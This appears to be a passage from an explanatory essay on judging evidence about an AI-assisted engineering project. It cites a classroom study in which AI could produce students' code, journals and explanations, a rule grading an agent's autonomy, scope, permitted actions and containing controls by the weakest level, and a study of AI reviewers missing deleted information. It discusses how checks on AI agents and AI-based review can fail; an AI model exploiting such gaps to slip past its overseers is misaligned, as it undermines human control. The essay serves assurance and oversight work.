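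The file on the network split might contain a design, a risk assessment, test results and a summary for the board. If the same AI wrote all four, they will be consistent with each other whether or not the design is sound.

*When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (Shakiba, 2026) describes an engineering course that Shakiba taught to 87 students in Sydney. Students could let AI draft plans, write code and suggest tests, but had to choose the architecture, judge the evidence and approve changes themselves. Shakiba collected six kinds of evidence that they understood their work, including code, journals, reflections and spoken explanations. He concluded that these were not six independent checks, because a student could use AI to produce the code, journal, reflection and prepared explanation. Answers to questions in person were harder to fake, but each team had only two minutes of questioning,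 so usually only one or two members answered. The paper reports one teacher's first attempt, not a controlled test.

Hsu and colleagues have a rule that stops a thick file from hiding a weak part. They grade the evidence on four matters: how independently the agent acts (T), where it operates (O), which actions it may take (A) and what controls contain it (C). Level 1 means that the organisation merely asserts something, level 2 that it has tested it, and level 3 that an outside assessor has. The overall level is the lowest of the four:

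L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose an outside firm has tested the automatic cut's permissions and controls, and the utility has tested the detector at its own plant, but nobody has tested whether the night operator can restore access in time. The grades are 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the overall level is the lowest of them, 1. Paying for another outside test of the permissions would not raise the overall level.

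Using a different AI system to check the evidence has some experimental support. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together the systems found 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which combining systems probably increases, and results from psychology papers may not apply to firewall settings.

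All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The utility's forgotten modem would be the same kind of error, since it appears in neither the logs nor the AI's list. More AI reviewers reading the same file would probably miss it too, so the engineer should walk through the pumping stations and compare the cables with the list.
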